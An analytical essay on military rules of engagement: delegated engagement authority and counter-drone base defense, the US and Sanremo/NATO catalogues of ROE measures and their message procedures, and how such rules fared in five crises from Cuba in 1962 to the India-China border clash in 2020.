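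Planners try to make such cases rare. The U.S. Army recommends plans with primary, alternate, contingency and emergency means of communication, and the backups must not depend on the primary. A second radio that uses the same relay station does not meet this requirement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also want the airspace plan to cover everything from a slight to a complete loss of communications, with detailed procedures for engaging targets when contact is poor.

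### Planned strikes and expected civilian harm

Before a strike on a ground target, military staff estimate how many civilians it is likely to harm, and a larger estimate requires approval from someone of higher rank. The power to approve is called target engagement authority. A colonel might approve a strike on a missile launcher in an empty field, for example, but a general would have to approve it if the launcher were beside an apartment block. The thresholds vary between operations and are often secret. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting at the Pentagon during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, later said that a strike expected to kill 30 or more civilians needed approval from the secretary of defense or the president.

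A strike on a building can wait for a general's approval because the building will usually still be there the next day. Waiting may delay the strike by a few hours, and sometimes the target is lost. In air defense, people under attack can die during the wait, so commanders tend to delegate authority to lower levels as targets get faster, regardless of who might be on board.

The scale would also be hard to apply to air defense. An airliner may carry 200 people, and a planned strike expected to kill that many civilians would need approval from a very high level. But a crew that mistakes an airliner for an enemy would estimate zero civilian deaths, so the estimate can't reveal the mistake. A scale based on how doubtful the identification is would fit the problem better. Keeping decisions about aircraft at sector level roughly does this by having a second person check the identification.

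The joint force commander may also designate some urgent ground targets, such as mobile missile launchers, as time-sensitive, which means that forces act against them whenever and wherever they find them. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the commander has already assessed and approved the higher risk. This advance approval lets subordinates act quickly, as preplanned responses do in air defense.

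### Base commanders and small drones

Militaries have delegated some of this authority to the commanders of individual bases because of small drones. These drones are cheap and often appear close to their targets, and people at a base may see one that no regional headquarters has detected.

In an overseas theater, the base commander's authority to engage comes through the air-defense chain. In a hypothetical example from the U.S. Air Force's 2025 advisory, a base commander receives authority, through the order that governs the airspace, to use the base's own weapons inside its defense zone. The base's operations center then runs the defense, but the area air defense commander still sets the limits and may take control of any weapon that could help protect the wider theater.

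The Air Force plans to spread its aircraft over many small airfields in wartime, but *No Base Is Safe*, an article published by its Air University, warns that without deliberate planning, the Army's air defenses may never arrive at the same place as these aircraft or come under the same authority. It says joint doctrine endorses layered defenses but "falls short in execution detail". A base commander could have permission to defend the airfield but too few weapons to do it.

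Unless a war plan is active or national leaders have given an order, a base commander inside the United States acts under the standing rules for the use of force or federal law, not under the military command responsible for defending North America. According to the U.S. Air Force, coordination with local, state and federal agencies can delay a response unless commanders plan for it.

The Pentagon loosened the domestic rules in guidance that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed on 8 December 2025. It became public on 26 January 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The announcement, the Department of War's *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland*, came from an Army-led task force that the Pentagon had set up in August 2025. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.)

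The new guidance removes the "fence-line" limit on the area that a base commander could defend against drones, although the announcement gives no new distance. Unauthorized surveillance of a protected facility now explicitly counts as a threat, and commanders may use the "totality of circumstances" to judge whether a drone is a threat. The secretaries who run the military services may decide which facilities qualify for protection and may delegate that power to their service chiefs. Trained and certified contractors may operate the counter-drone equipment.

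Of the three powers, identification has changed most clearly. A base commander has more freedom to decide that a drone is a threat, and the threshold is lower than the hostile act or hostile intent that the standing rules of engagement require for self-defense. A drone that only takes photographs could meet the new threshold. The announcement is less clear about engagement authority. It promises commanders "expanded authority and flexibility" but doesn't specify which weapons they may use or whether they must call anyone before firing. A task force spokesman told DefenseScoop that commanders were "fully empowered to develop base defense plans", which doesn't necessarily include permission to shoot.

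Much therefore depends on the procedures that each base writes for itself. The Department of War gave commanders 60 days to issue them.

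## How are rules of engagement written as measures that commanders request and receive?

Base commanders may write much of their own drone procedure, but for operations abroad, military staffs usually assemble the ROE from a catalogue of ready-made rules called measures. Each measure permits, forbids or limits one kind of action, such as firing warning shots or entering another state's waters. A commander who needs a measure that isn't in force requests it from a superior in a fixed-format message.

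When no measure covers an action, the US standing rules generally let a commander go ahead if the action is lawful, while NATO's rules, the other main design, require the commander to get a measure first.

### When no measure covers an action

The US standing rules are in CJCSI 3121.01B, an instruction that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in June 2005. The Department of Defense (2023) released a copy in response to a freedom-of-information request but withheld the text of most measures. The department didn't mention a newer edition in its letter, and the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a reference work for military lawyers, still surveyed this one, but there may be a newer edition that isn't public.

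The instruction describes the standing rules as "permissive in nature". A commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic to accomplish the mission unless it needs higher approval or a supplemental measure restricts it. The approval comes from the secretary of defense or from a combatant commander, who typically directs all US forces in one region of the world. Supplemental measures are numbered additions to the standing rules, and the number shows who controls them.

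| Numbers | Who may put the measure into force |
|---|---|
| 001–099 | The secretary of defense or, for some matters, the president |
| 100–199 | A combatant commander, unless the secretary withholds the power |
| 200–699 | Any commander, unless a higher authority withholds the power |

In the last block, the 300s are for operations at sea, the 400s for the air and the 500s for land. The 600s are reserved for space and were still empty in 2005.

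Outside the secretary's block, commanders use the measures mainly to restrain their subordinates, because the permissive default already gives them most of the authority they need. They may also use a measure to authorize an action explicitly if a subordinate is unsure. A commander at any level may tighten ROE that the secretary has approved, but the secretary must be told as soon as practicable, presumably because a force under tighter rules may be unable to do what the secretary sent it to do.

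Commanders may use these measures to limit self-defense by individual members of a unit, but not to limit the unit commander's right to defend the unit.

One of the most important permissions depends instead on a declaration that a force is hostile. Once the appropriate authority makes that declaration, US troops may engage the force's members without first seeing a hostile act or hostile intent. The department withheld the paragraphs about who may make it.

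A measure's number and its meaning are each unclassified, but the two together are confidential. The released copy still contains a few complete pairs. Measure 009 concerns the protection and evacuation of designated citizens of third countries, and measure 023 lets a combatant commander approve material for psychological operations, with a blank for restrictions. Neither reveals much about when anyone may shoot, so outsiders know how the catalogue is organized but not most of what it contains.

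The same instruction reverses the default inside the United States. Troops who support civil authorities or guard bases there follow separate standing rules for the use of force, and they need the secretary's permission for any weapon or tactic those rules don't approve. So the choice between the two designs depends on the situation as well as the country.

NATO's catalogue is a Military Committee document, MC 362/1. NATO has not published it, so the public knows it only from secondhand accounts. In outline, it is a list of numbered measures. The North Atlantic Council, in which all member governments have to agree, authorizes the measures each mission may use. Except in self-defense, the force may use only those measures.

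The best public example of this design is the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (2009), which Vestner quotes. Cole, Drew and colleagues, from the British, Canadian and Australian forces and the US Naval War College, wrote it as a catalogue that any country may use, so that officers from different countries could discuss ROE without revealing their own classified rules. It is still used for teaching, and the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *2024 Provisional Program ROE* (2024) asked students to read it before the course. The US Naval War College has also published a *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* with much the same purpose. The Sanremo handbook uses its own numbering, so readers can't infer from it what a NATO measure with a similar number would permit.

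Cole and colleagues call their approach "restrictive". If the ROE do not address a measure, commanders must assume they have no authority to carry it out, apart from individual and unit self-defense. Ships and aircraft may still exercise their ordinary rights of navigation and overflight without a measure. Troops may also fire directly at a target, or indirectly if someone can observe where the shells land, unless a measure forbids it. Unobserved indirect fire needs permission.

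Under the US design, a commander may do something lawful that Washington would have forbidden if anyone had thought of it. The restrictive design can cause delay, because a commander who meets a situation the drafters didn't foresee has to wait for an answer. An alliance probably has more reason to accept this delay, because each government can see exactly what it has agreed to.

In practice, the Sanremo and US approaches can produce similar rules. Sanremo rule 20 C permits deadly force to accomplish the mission, which is almost as broad as the US default. A US secretary of defense could also add enough restrictions to leave a force authorized to do little more than defend itself.

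### Numbers, letters and blanks

The Sanremo catalogue has 14 groups of rules, including self-defense, targeting in armed conflict, geographic positioning and air operations. Each group contains numbered series, and each series regulates one activity. A letter identifies each rule within a series.

Many series begin with a prohibition and become more permissive. In series 23, for example, rule 23 A prohibits warning shots, 23 B permits them near particular people or objects, 23 C permits them to make someone comply with particular instructions, and 23 D permits them without any such condition. The prohibition is useful even in a restrictive system, because a captain who reads 23 A knows that somebody considered warning shots and decided against them. If the ROE omitted them, the captain might wonder whether the staff had forgotten.

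Cole and colleagues mark the blanks with the word "SPECIFY". The drafter of rule 53 A, for example, has to fill in how close a ship may come and to whom. Other blanks take a nationality, a type of weapon, an area or a purpose. If no rule fits, the drafter writes a new one under a spare letter or number.

In Series 31, on identifying targets, the drafter fills in the blank in rule 31 C by choosing from 13 means of identification and deciding how many a crew needs, and in what combination. The list includes sight, an IFF reply, thermal imaging, a magnetic signature, and the track's origin and behavior. A series like this could supply the standard that weapons tight leaves to the ROE. Such a rule is more exact than a demand for "positive identification", but two means aren't always independent evidence, because the same silhouette can mislead a crew on both a thermal camera and a daylight camera.

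Every set of ROE must contain a rule on each of these subjects, even if the rule is a prohibition: individual self-defense, unit self-defense, the protection of others, warnings and the carrying of weapons. Missions that go beyond self-defense also need a rule on using force to accomplish the mission. In an armed conflict, the drafter adds rules on military targets and on neutrals.

### Request, authorization, implementation and cancellation

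The Sanremo procedure uses three kinds of message. A commander who wants a rule added, changed or cancelled sends a request, called a ROEREQ, which must explain why the change is necessary and what will happen without it. The higher headquarters grants or refuses the request in a ROEAUTH. If headquarters grants it, the commander sends subordinates a ROEIMP to put the change into effect, and may add restrictions or withhold part of what it granted.

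A commander may also retain a rule, which means that subordinates can see it on their list but may not use it until a named officer approves. The approval may cover one case or a particular period, area or mission. Subordinates request it by the quickest appropriate means and confirm the request formally afterward. Retaining rules allows a catalogue of rules to include the graded authority that air defenders use.

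Each message has the same five paragraphs: the reason, the new rules, the rules it cancels, the rules still in force and any remarks. A headquarters cancels a rule by naming it in the third paragraph and leaving it out of the fourth. Every message repeats the complete list, so a ship needs to keep only the latest message. A ship that misses a message still has a complete but outdated list.

Cole and colleagues illustrate the cycle with an invented operation to enforce UN sanctions against a country called Alpha. Warships from neighboring Bravo are harassing the force, and Bravo lets smugglers use its waters. The commander at sea asks for two rules. Rule 20 D would permit deadly force against anyone who uses force to interfere with the mission, and a new rule, 50 F, would let ships enter Bravo's territorial sea to disrupt smuggling. Headquarters grants 20 D but refuses 50 F while the UN secretary-general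 pursues a diplomatic solution.

The refusal acts as a check on escalation. The commander has a military reason to enter Bravo's waters, but the headquarters knows about a negotiation that the commander might not know about. Under a permissive default, the commander would have to ask only if somebody had already restricted entry or reserved the decision, or if entry would be unlawful.

The sample messages also contain a mistake. The first paragraph of the authorization says that rule 20 C is granted, but the second grants 20 D. The mistake does little harm here because 20 C was already in force. In a real operation, one wrong letter could give a ship unintended permission to kill. The requirement to write out the full text of each rule helps, because a captain who reads both paragraphs may notice the mismatch.

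The US procedure is similar. Commanders number their requests and approvals in separate sequences, so one headquarters may answer another's first request with its own fifth approval. Requests for approval by the secretary of defense go through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Department of Defense makes operations staff responsible for drafting the ROE, with help from military lawyers, and for making sure that the whole force uses only the current version.

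None of these messages can help a crew with a cruise missile 83 seconds away, so staffs have to obtain the measures beforehand.

### A profile for a naval patrol

Suppose a government sends two frigates in peacetime to protect a ship repairing a communications cable in international waters. Small boats from a neighboring state have been harassing the repair ship. A short ROE profile might use the following Sanremo rules. The wording is condensed, and italics mark the words that fill the blanks.

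| Rule | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 10 C | Force up to and including deadly force in individual self-defense |
| 11 C | The same in unit self-defense of *the two frigates* |
| 12 C | The same to protect *the crew of the repair ship* |
| 20 A | Non-deadly force to accomplish the mission |
| 23 A | No warning shots |
| 50 A | No entry into *the territorial sea* of *the neighboring state* |
| 60 B | Permission to give warnings |
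| 70 F | Permission for members of the force to carry weapons |

Series 23 regulates warning shots other than in self-defense, so a captain under Rule 23 A may still fire one when facing an imminent attack. Cole and colleagues write that forces must choose the least harmful option when time and circumstances permit.

After a week of harassment, the commander asks for rule 20 D and receives it. All the other rules stay in force.

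| What a boat does | Before | After 20 D |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the repair ship's path without touching it | The frigates may use warnings and non-deadly force | No change, unless blocking counts as force |
| Forcibly cuts the line holding the cable, endangering nobody | The frigates may use warnings and non-deadly force | They may use force up to and including deadly force |
| Aims a machine gun at the repair crew, apparently about to fire | The frigates may use force up to and including deadly force | No change |
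| Cuts the line and escapes into the neighboring state's waters | The frigates may not follow | No change |

Only the second case clearly changes. The frigates may now kill people to stop them from damaging a cable. The law still applies, and the force must be reasonable and necessary for the mission. As Cole and colleagues note, some countries permit deadly force outside armed conflict only in self-defense, so a frigate from one of those countries could not use 20 D even if the other frigates could.

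The commander could have requested a narrower measure, Rule 41 B, which permits deadly force to protect particular property. Listing only the cable and the line in the rule's blank would cover the same attack but not, for example, an attempt to seize the frigates' own unarmed boats.

A US captain might not need to request permission, because the Department of Defense counts force "used directly to preclude or impede the mission" as a hostile act. Cutting the line would arguably qualify, and the captain could then respond in self-defense with necessary and proportional force. The Sanremo system appears to require an additional permission for such a response, while the US system could allow it through its definition of a hostile act, so two navies can both claim to fire only in self-defense but mean different things by it.

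A measure can be risky even if it permits no force. Rule 60 D lets a ship switch on its fire-control radar as a warning. Cole and colleagues list illumination with fire-control radar as a way to find out whether someone is hostile, but they also list illumination with radar as a sign of hostile intent. A ship that uses its radar to test another ship's intent may therefore appear hostile itself.

### How much of the vocabulary is formal

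A good deal of the Sanremo catalogue consists of fixed choices or blanks that take a definite value.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Level of force | Rules distinguish between no force, non-deadly force, and force up to and including deadly force |
| Area | 57 D applies to units that enter a particular area without permission |
| Distance | 53 A sets a minimum distance from other forces |
| Target class | 30 A permits attacks on declared hostile forces, such as the combatants of a named country |
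| Weapon | 100 B prohibits air-to-surface munitions that aren't precision weapons |
| Identification | 31 C sets the number and combination of means |
| Approving rank | A note to any rule can name the officer who retains it |
| Time | 141 C permits forces to neutralize a satellite for a particular duration |

Time is the least developed of these. Few rules have a blank for a time limit, although an officer who retains a rule may release it for a limited period. Most measures last until someone cancels them, so a permission that suited the first night of a crisis may still be in force a month later because nobody has reviewed it.

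The rest of the wording has to be interpreted. Rule 20 D depends on what counts as "force" and what it means to "interfere" with a mission. Other rules require a "serious crime" or "reasonable grounds for suspecting" a ship of piracy. Under the handbook's model card for soldiers, they may use no more force than is "necessary to neutralise the threat", a version of what soldiers often call minimum force. Nobody can calculate that amount without knowing what the threat is and what would stop it. Even the blanks may require judgment, because many are for "circumstances", which a drafter can fill with a whole paragraph of terms that need interpreting.

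Policy limits are sometimes easier to state exactly than legal ones. The proportionality rule in the law of armed conflict doesn't set a number of acceptable civilian deaths, but a commander may set a stricter limit that does, such as a ban on attacks expected to kill more than a certain number of civilians, or on attacks likely to harm any. Staff still have to estimate the expected deaths, but they no longer have to decide how many the target would justify. Cole and colleagues say that such limits generally don't apply in self-defense.

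Their checklist for attacks also mixes steps a computer could do with steps that need a person. It has 11 numbered steps, nearly all of them yes-or-no questions. The second, whether the target is on a list of prohibited or restricted targets, can be answered with a lookup. But a person still has to judge whether destroying the target would bring a "definite military advantage" (the fourth step) and whether civilian harm would be excessive (the tenth).

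Software could already catch some drafting errors, because they are mistakes of form and finding them requires no knowledge of the sea. The handbook's sample ROE for the sanctions operation omit the compulsory rules on warnings and on carrying weapons. The request for entry into Bravo's waters uses a spare number, 50 F, even though rule 50 D already permits entry into a particular area for a particular purpose and has blanks for both.

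Deciding which rule prevails when two overlap would be harder. According to Cole and colleagues, permission to use deadly force includes every lesser degree of force that the law allows. They also tell commanders to assume that they may not do what the ROE don't address. Suppose a boat is cutting the line, and one of the frigates has rule 20 D but no rule from series 24, which governs disabling fire, meaning shots intended to stop a vessel. The first principle seems to let the frigate shoot out the boat's engine, since that is a lesser use of force than killing the crew, but the second seems to forbid it because the frigate has no rule on disabling fire.

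The sample ROE point toward the second answer. They permit deadly force to accomplish the mission, but the commander of the operation retains authority over the rule on disabling fire. The drafters evidently expected the specific rule to limit the general one, so that a ship has to ask before it shoots at an engine. But read literally, the rules might require the ship to ask before shooting at the engine and not before shooting at the helmsman. An experienced captain would see that nobody could have intended this. Anyone writing these rules as code would have to state which rule takes priority.

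## Have rules of engagement kept crises from escalating?

Rules of engagement have a mixed record in crises. In 1982 a British submarine followed an Argentine cruiser for more than a day without attacking, because its rules didn't allow it to. In 1962 two Soviet generals in Cuba had an American aircraft shot down without permission.

The political scientist Scott Sagan described the basic problem in "Rules of Engagement", a 1991 article in *Security Studies*. If the rules are too loose, a crew may start or widen a war by firing when its government didn't want it to, and if they are too tight, it may hold its fire and lose its ship.

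Loosening a rule makes one of these failures less likely and the other more likely. Commanders face much the same trade-off when they choose between weapons free and weapons tight, but in a crisis a mistake could start a war. Better information or more time can reduce both risks, but rewording the rule usually can't.

*Rules of Engagement*, a primer by the Canadian naval officer Phillips, opens with an example from the months before the 1991 Gulf War. An Iraqi MiG-25 flew six to ten miles into Saudi Arabia, and coalition fighters had locked on and were ready to fire when it turned back. The American commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, reminded his operations officer that he did not want to start the war over a single aircraft, and told him to review the rules. The fighters had apparently followed those rules, but tightening them might let the next MiG get through and drop a bomb.

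Sagan's argument can be tested on five well-documented crises by asking which escalation gate was in place in each, who could change it and how fast, and whether it held.

### Cuba, 1962

After the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba in October 1962, President Kennedy told his advisers to bring him no recommendation until they all agreed or it was clear that they couldn't, according to a participant's account published by the Arms Control Association. He then chose a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. His proclamation of 23 October allowed force only in self-defense or if a ship refused to comply after reasonable efforts to communicate with it.

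Kennedy could change this limit within hours, and he supervised it closely. He let a Soviet tanker, the *Bucharest*, pass on 25 October. The next day the navy boarded the *Marucla*, a Lebanese-flagged freighter under Soviet charter, and found no weapons. American warships did not fire on any merchant ship. However, Moscow had already ordered the ships carrying arms to turn back, so the limit was never tested on one of them.

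The hunt for Soviet submarines was less controlled. American destroyers dropped small practice charges to signal submerged submarines to surface. Washington had sent Moscow a description of the signal, but the submarine captains seem not to have received it. One crew member of the submarine B-59 later said that on 27 October its captain took the charges for an attack and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, though others dispute parts of this account.

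On the same day, Soviet officers shot down a U-2 reconnaissance plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. By most accounts, Moscow had told Soviet crews not to fire at American aircraft unless the Americans attacked. The senior Soviet officer on the island was General Issa Pliyev. According to Station HYPO's *Without a Warning* (2016), the air-defense radars had gone into full combat mode the night before, so officers could follow Anderson's route as he flew it.

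According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, regimental commanders pressed their division's command post for permission to fire, and its staff telephoned Pliyev's headquarters. The duty officer there was General Stepan Grechko, who was in charge of Soviet air defenses on the island. He and another deputy, General Leonid Garbuz, tried to get a decision from Pliyev. An aide said he was unavailable, possibly because of kidney disease, according to HistoryNet. The plane was about to leave with photographs of Soviet positions, including tactical nuclear missiles near the American base at Guantánamo. Grechko gave the order to fire at 11:16 am, and two missiles hit the plane three minutes later, according to Space Daily.

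In *Note, R. Malinovsky to Comrade N.S. Khruschev* (1962), the Soviet defense minister told Khrushchev that the U-2 had followed its route over Cuba for an hour and 21 minutes and was shot down to keep its photographs from the Americans. That reason is not self-defense. The generals had far more time to decide than a crew facing a cruise missile, but their superior did not come to the telephone, and they apparently had no clear rule to hold fire if he did not answer.

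Malinovsky's *Telegram from TROSTNIK* (1962), sent the next day under the minister's code name, told Pliyev that he had been "too hasty" because an agreement was emerging. The rebuke was mild, as a translator's note to Malinovsky and Ivanov points out. Within about a day of its earlier controls failing, Moscow also barred Pliyev from using the missiles again and from sending up fighters.

Kennedy's control over American retaliation did hold. His advisers had agreed several days earlier that if the Soviets shot down a U-2, they would recommend bombing the missile site responsible. Kennedy had kept the final decision for himself, and he waited. On the day of the shootdown, another U-2 had strayed over the Soviet Union, prompting him to remark that there is "always some SOB who doesn't get the word" (National Security Archive, 2022). Meanwhile, Cuban gunners, who answered to Fidel Castro and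 not to Moscow, were firing at low-flying American planes.

### The Falklands, 1982

Britain used a geographic boundary to limit its use of force in the Falklands War. After Argentina invaded the islands in April 1982, Britain declared a total exclusion zone with a radius of 200 nautical miles and announced that it would attack Argentine ships inside it. British submarines were under tighter rules outside the zone.

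On 2 May the submarine HMS *Conqueror* was following the cruiser *General Belgrano* outside the zone. Admiral Sandy Woodward, the task force commander, believed an Argentine aircraft carrier was approaching from the north while the cruiser closed in from the south. A ministerial answer in Hansard (1982), the record of the British Parliament, says he feared *Conqueror* would lose the cruiser in the shallow water over the Burdwood Bank. This is Sagan's second danger, a rule so tight that it leaves a navy's own ships exposed.

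Woodward's memoirs describe his attempt to get around the rule. He ordered *Conqueror* to attack, knowing he had no authority to do so because the submarine took its orders from fleet headquarters in England. Headquarters withdrew the order before the submarine could act on it and took the request to ministers. Woodward wrote that he had expected this and wanted to show how urgent the matter was.

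Margaret Thatcher called several members of her war cabinet and military chiefs together for a decision at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, she recalls in an extract on the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Decision to sink the Belgrano*. The foreign secretary, Francis Pym, was in America, so his ministry's senior official attended. The meeting took about 20 minutes, according to The Guardian, and the Margaret Thatcher Foundation dates the official record to 12:45 pm British time. Thatcher later told Parliament that the new rule permitted attacks on Argentine warships outside the zone but within certain geographical limits (Hansard, 1985). *Conqueror* torpedoed the cruiser *Belgrano* about seven hours after the meeting, and 323 people died.

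The rule did restrain the submarine, which attacked only after ministers changed it, but the attack was still the deadliest event of the war. *Sinking the Belgrano*, in The Independent, notes that the *Belgrano* was steaming away from the British ships when *Conqueror* hit it, although the government told Parliament that the *Belgrano* had changed course many times that day. According to the NZ Herald, Peru's president had proposed a peace plan 14 hours before the sinking, and Argentina rejected it afterwards. However, Argentina's main surface warships stayed close to its coast for the rest of the war.

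An escalation gate can ensure that ministers make the decision, but they may still make it quickly and with little information. Critics quoted in The Guardian suspected that the navy wanted to "bounce" ministers into the decision, but the ministers may have been more willing than that suggests. *Belgrano Papers*, which draws on leaked official documents, reports that they had ordered an attack on the Argentine carrier two days earlier, although Pym and the attorney general cautioned that attacking without warning was likely to be illegal. The submarine sent to find the carrier did not find it.

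### USS *Stark*, 1987

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi fighter hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two Exocet missiles as it patrolled the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship never fired at the plane or the missiles. Iraq called the attack a mistake, and the United States accepted the explanation.

The navy's investigation concluded that the *Stark*'s rules of engagement were not too tight. The rules required the usual test of hostile intent, which the captain could apply himself. The investigation found them sufficient for the ship to warn the aircraft and then defend itself "without absorbing the first hit", according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*. Investigators accused the captain of "laxness", and he and the weapons officer left the navy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*.

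The crew had reasons to think the aircraft was not a danger. Its flight profile was typical of the Iraqi air force, which had flown 330 such missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, according to the U.S. Naval Institute article. The admiral who punished the two officers conceded that the attack came from a source "considered not likely" to be hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. The captain's superiors were more worried about mines and "political incidents" than about air attack. The U.S. Naval Institute article argues that he had the authority to fire but that nobody expected him to use it.

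The *Stark*'s written rules were loose enough, but the crew behaved as if they were tight because of what everyone around them considered normal, so the case doesn't fit neatly under either loose or tight rules.

Within days of the attack, the American admiral in the Gulf said that his ships were on higher alert but their rules had not changed, according to The Press' *U.S. Navy begins inquiry into Stark incident* (1987). "We are not out here to shoot down aircraft indiscriminately," he said. Commanders later received revised rules, which emphasized that they did not have to wait to be shot at. The navy presented this as a clarification of authority that captains already had, though people often describe it as a loosening. Captains' sense of what their superiors wanted probably changed more than the rules did. In July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, operating under the revised rules, shot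 down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655.

### Turkey, 2012 to 2015

Turkey publicly loosened its rules of engagement after Syrian forces shot down a Turkish jet on 22 June 2012. Four days later, Prime Minister Recep Tayyip Erdoğan announced that Turkey would treat as a military target any Syrian military element that approached the border and posed "a security risk and danger" (Reuters, 2012). He did not promise retaliation. *Turkey, NATO assail Syria, but no retaliation for shoot-down seen* (Los Angeles Times, 2012) described the government as not keen to go to war.

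The new rule still left room for judgment. Within days Turkey scrambled six F-16s after Syrian helicopters were seen near the border, according to East Idaho News' *Turkey Scrambles F-16 Jets to Syrian Border*, but the helicopters did not cross it and the fighters did not fire. Turkey later shot down a Syrian helicopter in September 2013 and a Syrian MiG-23 in March 2014, according to Daily Sabah's *Ankara eases rules of engagement* (2016). Neither shootdown led to war between the two states.

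Russia began air strikes in Syria in September 2015, and Turkey then faced Russian aircraft along its border with Syria. On 24 November, Turkish F-16s shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber. Turkey told the UN Security Council that it had warned the aircraft ten times in five minutes and that the bomber had spent 17 seconds in Turkish airspace. Russia denied that its aircraft had crossed the border. Gunmen on the ground killed one of the two crew members as he parachuted down, and a Russian marine died in the rescue attempt.

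Ahmet Davutoğlu, by then prime minister, said that he had given the order. He was probably referring to a standing order, because seventeen seconds was too short to consult him, although the five minutes of warnings might have been long enough. Erdoğan, by then president, said two days later that Turkey might have acted differently if it had known that the aircraft was Russian. If so, the crews enforced a limit that their leaders had set with Syria in mind. Apparently nobody had revised it when Russia, a nuclear power, began flying in the same area.

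In Sagan's terms, the rule was too loose, at least for Russia. Russia imposed economic sanctions on Turkey and moved long-range air-defense missiles into Syria, but the two countries didn't go to war. Erdoğan sent a letter of regret in June 2016. That same week, Daily Sabah reported that Ankara was easing its rules to let NATO allies fly more patrols near the border, after several complained that they couldn't fly enough.

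### The border between India and China, 2020

In 1996, India and China agreed to an unusually strict limit on opening fire, which neither could formally change alone. Their troops may not fire within two kilometers of the Line of Actual Control, the disputed boundary between them. The Business Standard's *‘No restrictions on using firearms’* quotes the clause, which also bans blasting and hunting with guns. Reports differ on how patrols applied it. According to ThePrint, not all soldiers carried loaded firearms. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said that troops on border duty always carried arms but by long-standing practice did not use them in face-offs.

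On the night of 15 June 2020, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan valley with stones, clubs and metal rods. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China later acknowledged four deaths of its own. Neither government has said that anyone fired a gun.

The soldiers had rifles, if Jaishankar is right, yet they obeyed the ban on firing even while some of them were being beaten to death. No other restriction in these five crises held under such pressure. Gunfire between two nuclear powers would have been harder to contain than a brawl. But the ban may also have made the brawl more likely, because soldiers who don't expect anyone to shoot have less reason to avoid a shoving match.

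India relaxed its side of the arrangement within six days. The defense minister approved the change at a meeting with the military chiefs, according to The Phnom Penh Post, and commanders on the spot could now choose their own tactics and allow firearms in "extraordinary" circumstances. *India Lifting Arms Rules at Border Endangers Its Own Security* (2020), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, criticized the change. On 7 September the two armies accused each other of firing in the air, the first shots at the boundary in 45 years. Nobody reported a casualty. The governments later negotiated a series of withdrawals, and in October 2024 they agreed on patrol arrangements.

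The shots fired in September are weak evidence that loosening a rule has the effect Sagan feared. Both armies had by then moved tens of thousands of troops forward, and the tension alone might have led to the shooting.

### Telling the opponent

A government can also use its rules to signal to an opponent. India told China about the change through diplomatic and military channels, according to a source quoted by Swarajya. Erdoğan announced Turkey's change publicly. An opponent who knows the threshold can avoid crossing it by accident, and may take the announcement as a sign of resolve.

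In 1982, by contrast, Britain kept its rules secret. The government later said in Hansard (1984) that rules of engagement are classified and that it had not told Argentina or the UN Security Council that British ships might attack the *Belgrano* outside the exclusion zone. It relied instead on a general warning of 23 April that any Argentine warship or aircraft that threatened British forces would meet an appropriate response. A specific warning might have saved the cruiser's crew by making the ship turn back earlier, but it would also have revealed to the Argentine navy that a submarine was nearby.

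By publishing the zone in which it would attack, Britain seemed to suggest that ships outside it were safer. On 23 April it warned only in general terms that they might not be. An Argentine officer could have known both statements and still misjudged the risk.

Public thresholds have other drawbacks. They show an opponent how far it can go without drawing fire, which is one reason for NATO governments to stay vague about how they would respond to incursions into their airspace. A leader who announces a threshold may also feel bound to enforce it. And the message may not reach the people who need it, as in 1962, when Washington's description of its signals reached Moscow but apparently not the submarine crews.

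### Did leaders' caution matter more than the rules?

None of these crises led to the wider war that people feared, even when a control on the use of force failed. Soviet officers shot down the U-2 without permission, and Kennedy did not retaliate. Turkey shot down a Russian bomber, and Moscow responded with sanctions. Perhaps leaders who don't want a war will avoid one whatever their crews do, in which case the rules did little to prevent escalation.

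More recently, in January 2024, an Iranian-backed drone strike killed three American soldiers without starting a war between the United States and Iran (CNAS, 2024). Iran's large missile and drone attack on Israel that April did not lead to a full-scale war either. CNAS, a Washington think tank, argues that crossing a red line doesn't make war inevitable, because leaders can restrain themselves and communicate with the other side.

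Near the end of the Cold War, the historian Marc Trachtenberg found very little factual basis for the claim that events moved out of control in 1914. The First World War had been the standard example of leaders losing control to military plans, and Hymans (2023), in *RJISSF Policy Roundtable II-5*, credits Trachtenberg with demolishing that view. If he is right, accidental wars are rarer than advocates of strict rules tend to assume.

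Drawing on his experience as a naval officer and on operations in the Persian Gulf, Hayes (1989) concludes in *Naval Rules of Engagement* that the rules provide the framework for managing force, but that other factors play a significant part in the decision to use it. The captain of the *Stark*, for example, had all the permission he needed to defend his ship, but it did not fire.

The objection is strong, but it explains what leaders did after each incident better than what soldiers did during it. Ministers in Delhi and Beijing couldn't decide from moment to moment whether a soldier at Galwan should use his rifle. If their wish to avoid a war restrained him, it had to do so through a rule set beforehand or a habit based on one. Similarly, Thatcher could decide whether to sink the *Belgrano* only because fleet headquarters had stopped Woodward from deciding first. Rules let cautious leaders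 restrain people they can't reach in time, but are of little use if the leaders aren't cautious.

Rules of engagement can also reduce the number of incidents that leaders must let pass. Kennedy did not retaliate for the loss of one U-2, but he might have if a second had been shot down the next day. Moscow's order against further shootdowns made a second loss less likely.

The five cases can't show how much the rules reduced the risk of war, because historians rarely learn about the shots that a rule prevented, and the sample leaves out crises that ended in war. The evidence does support the narrower claim that gates worked best when someone with authority was reachable and the rule, such as a ban on firing, was simple enough to follow under stress. They did worse when the authority was silent or when the situation had changed since the rule was written.

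### Pressure for looser rules

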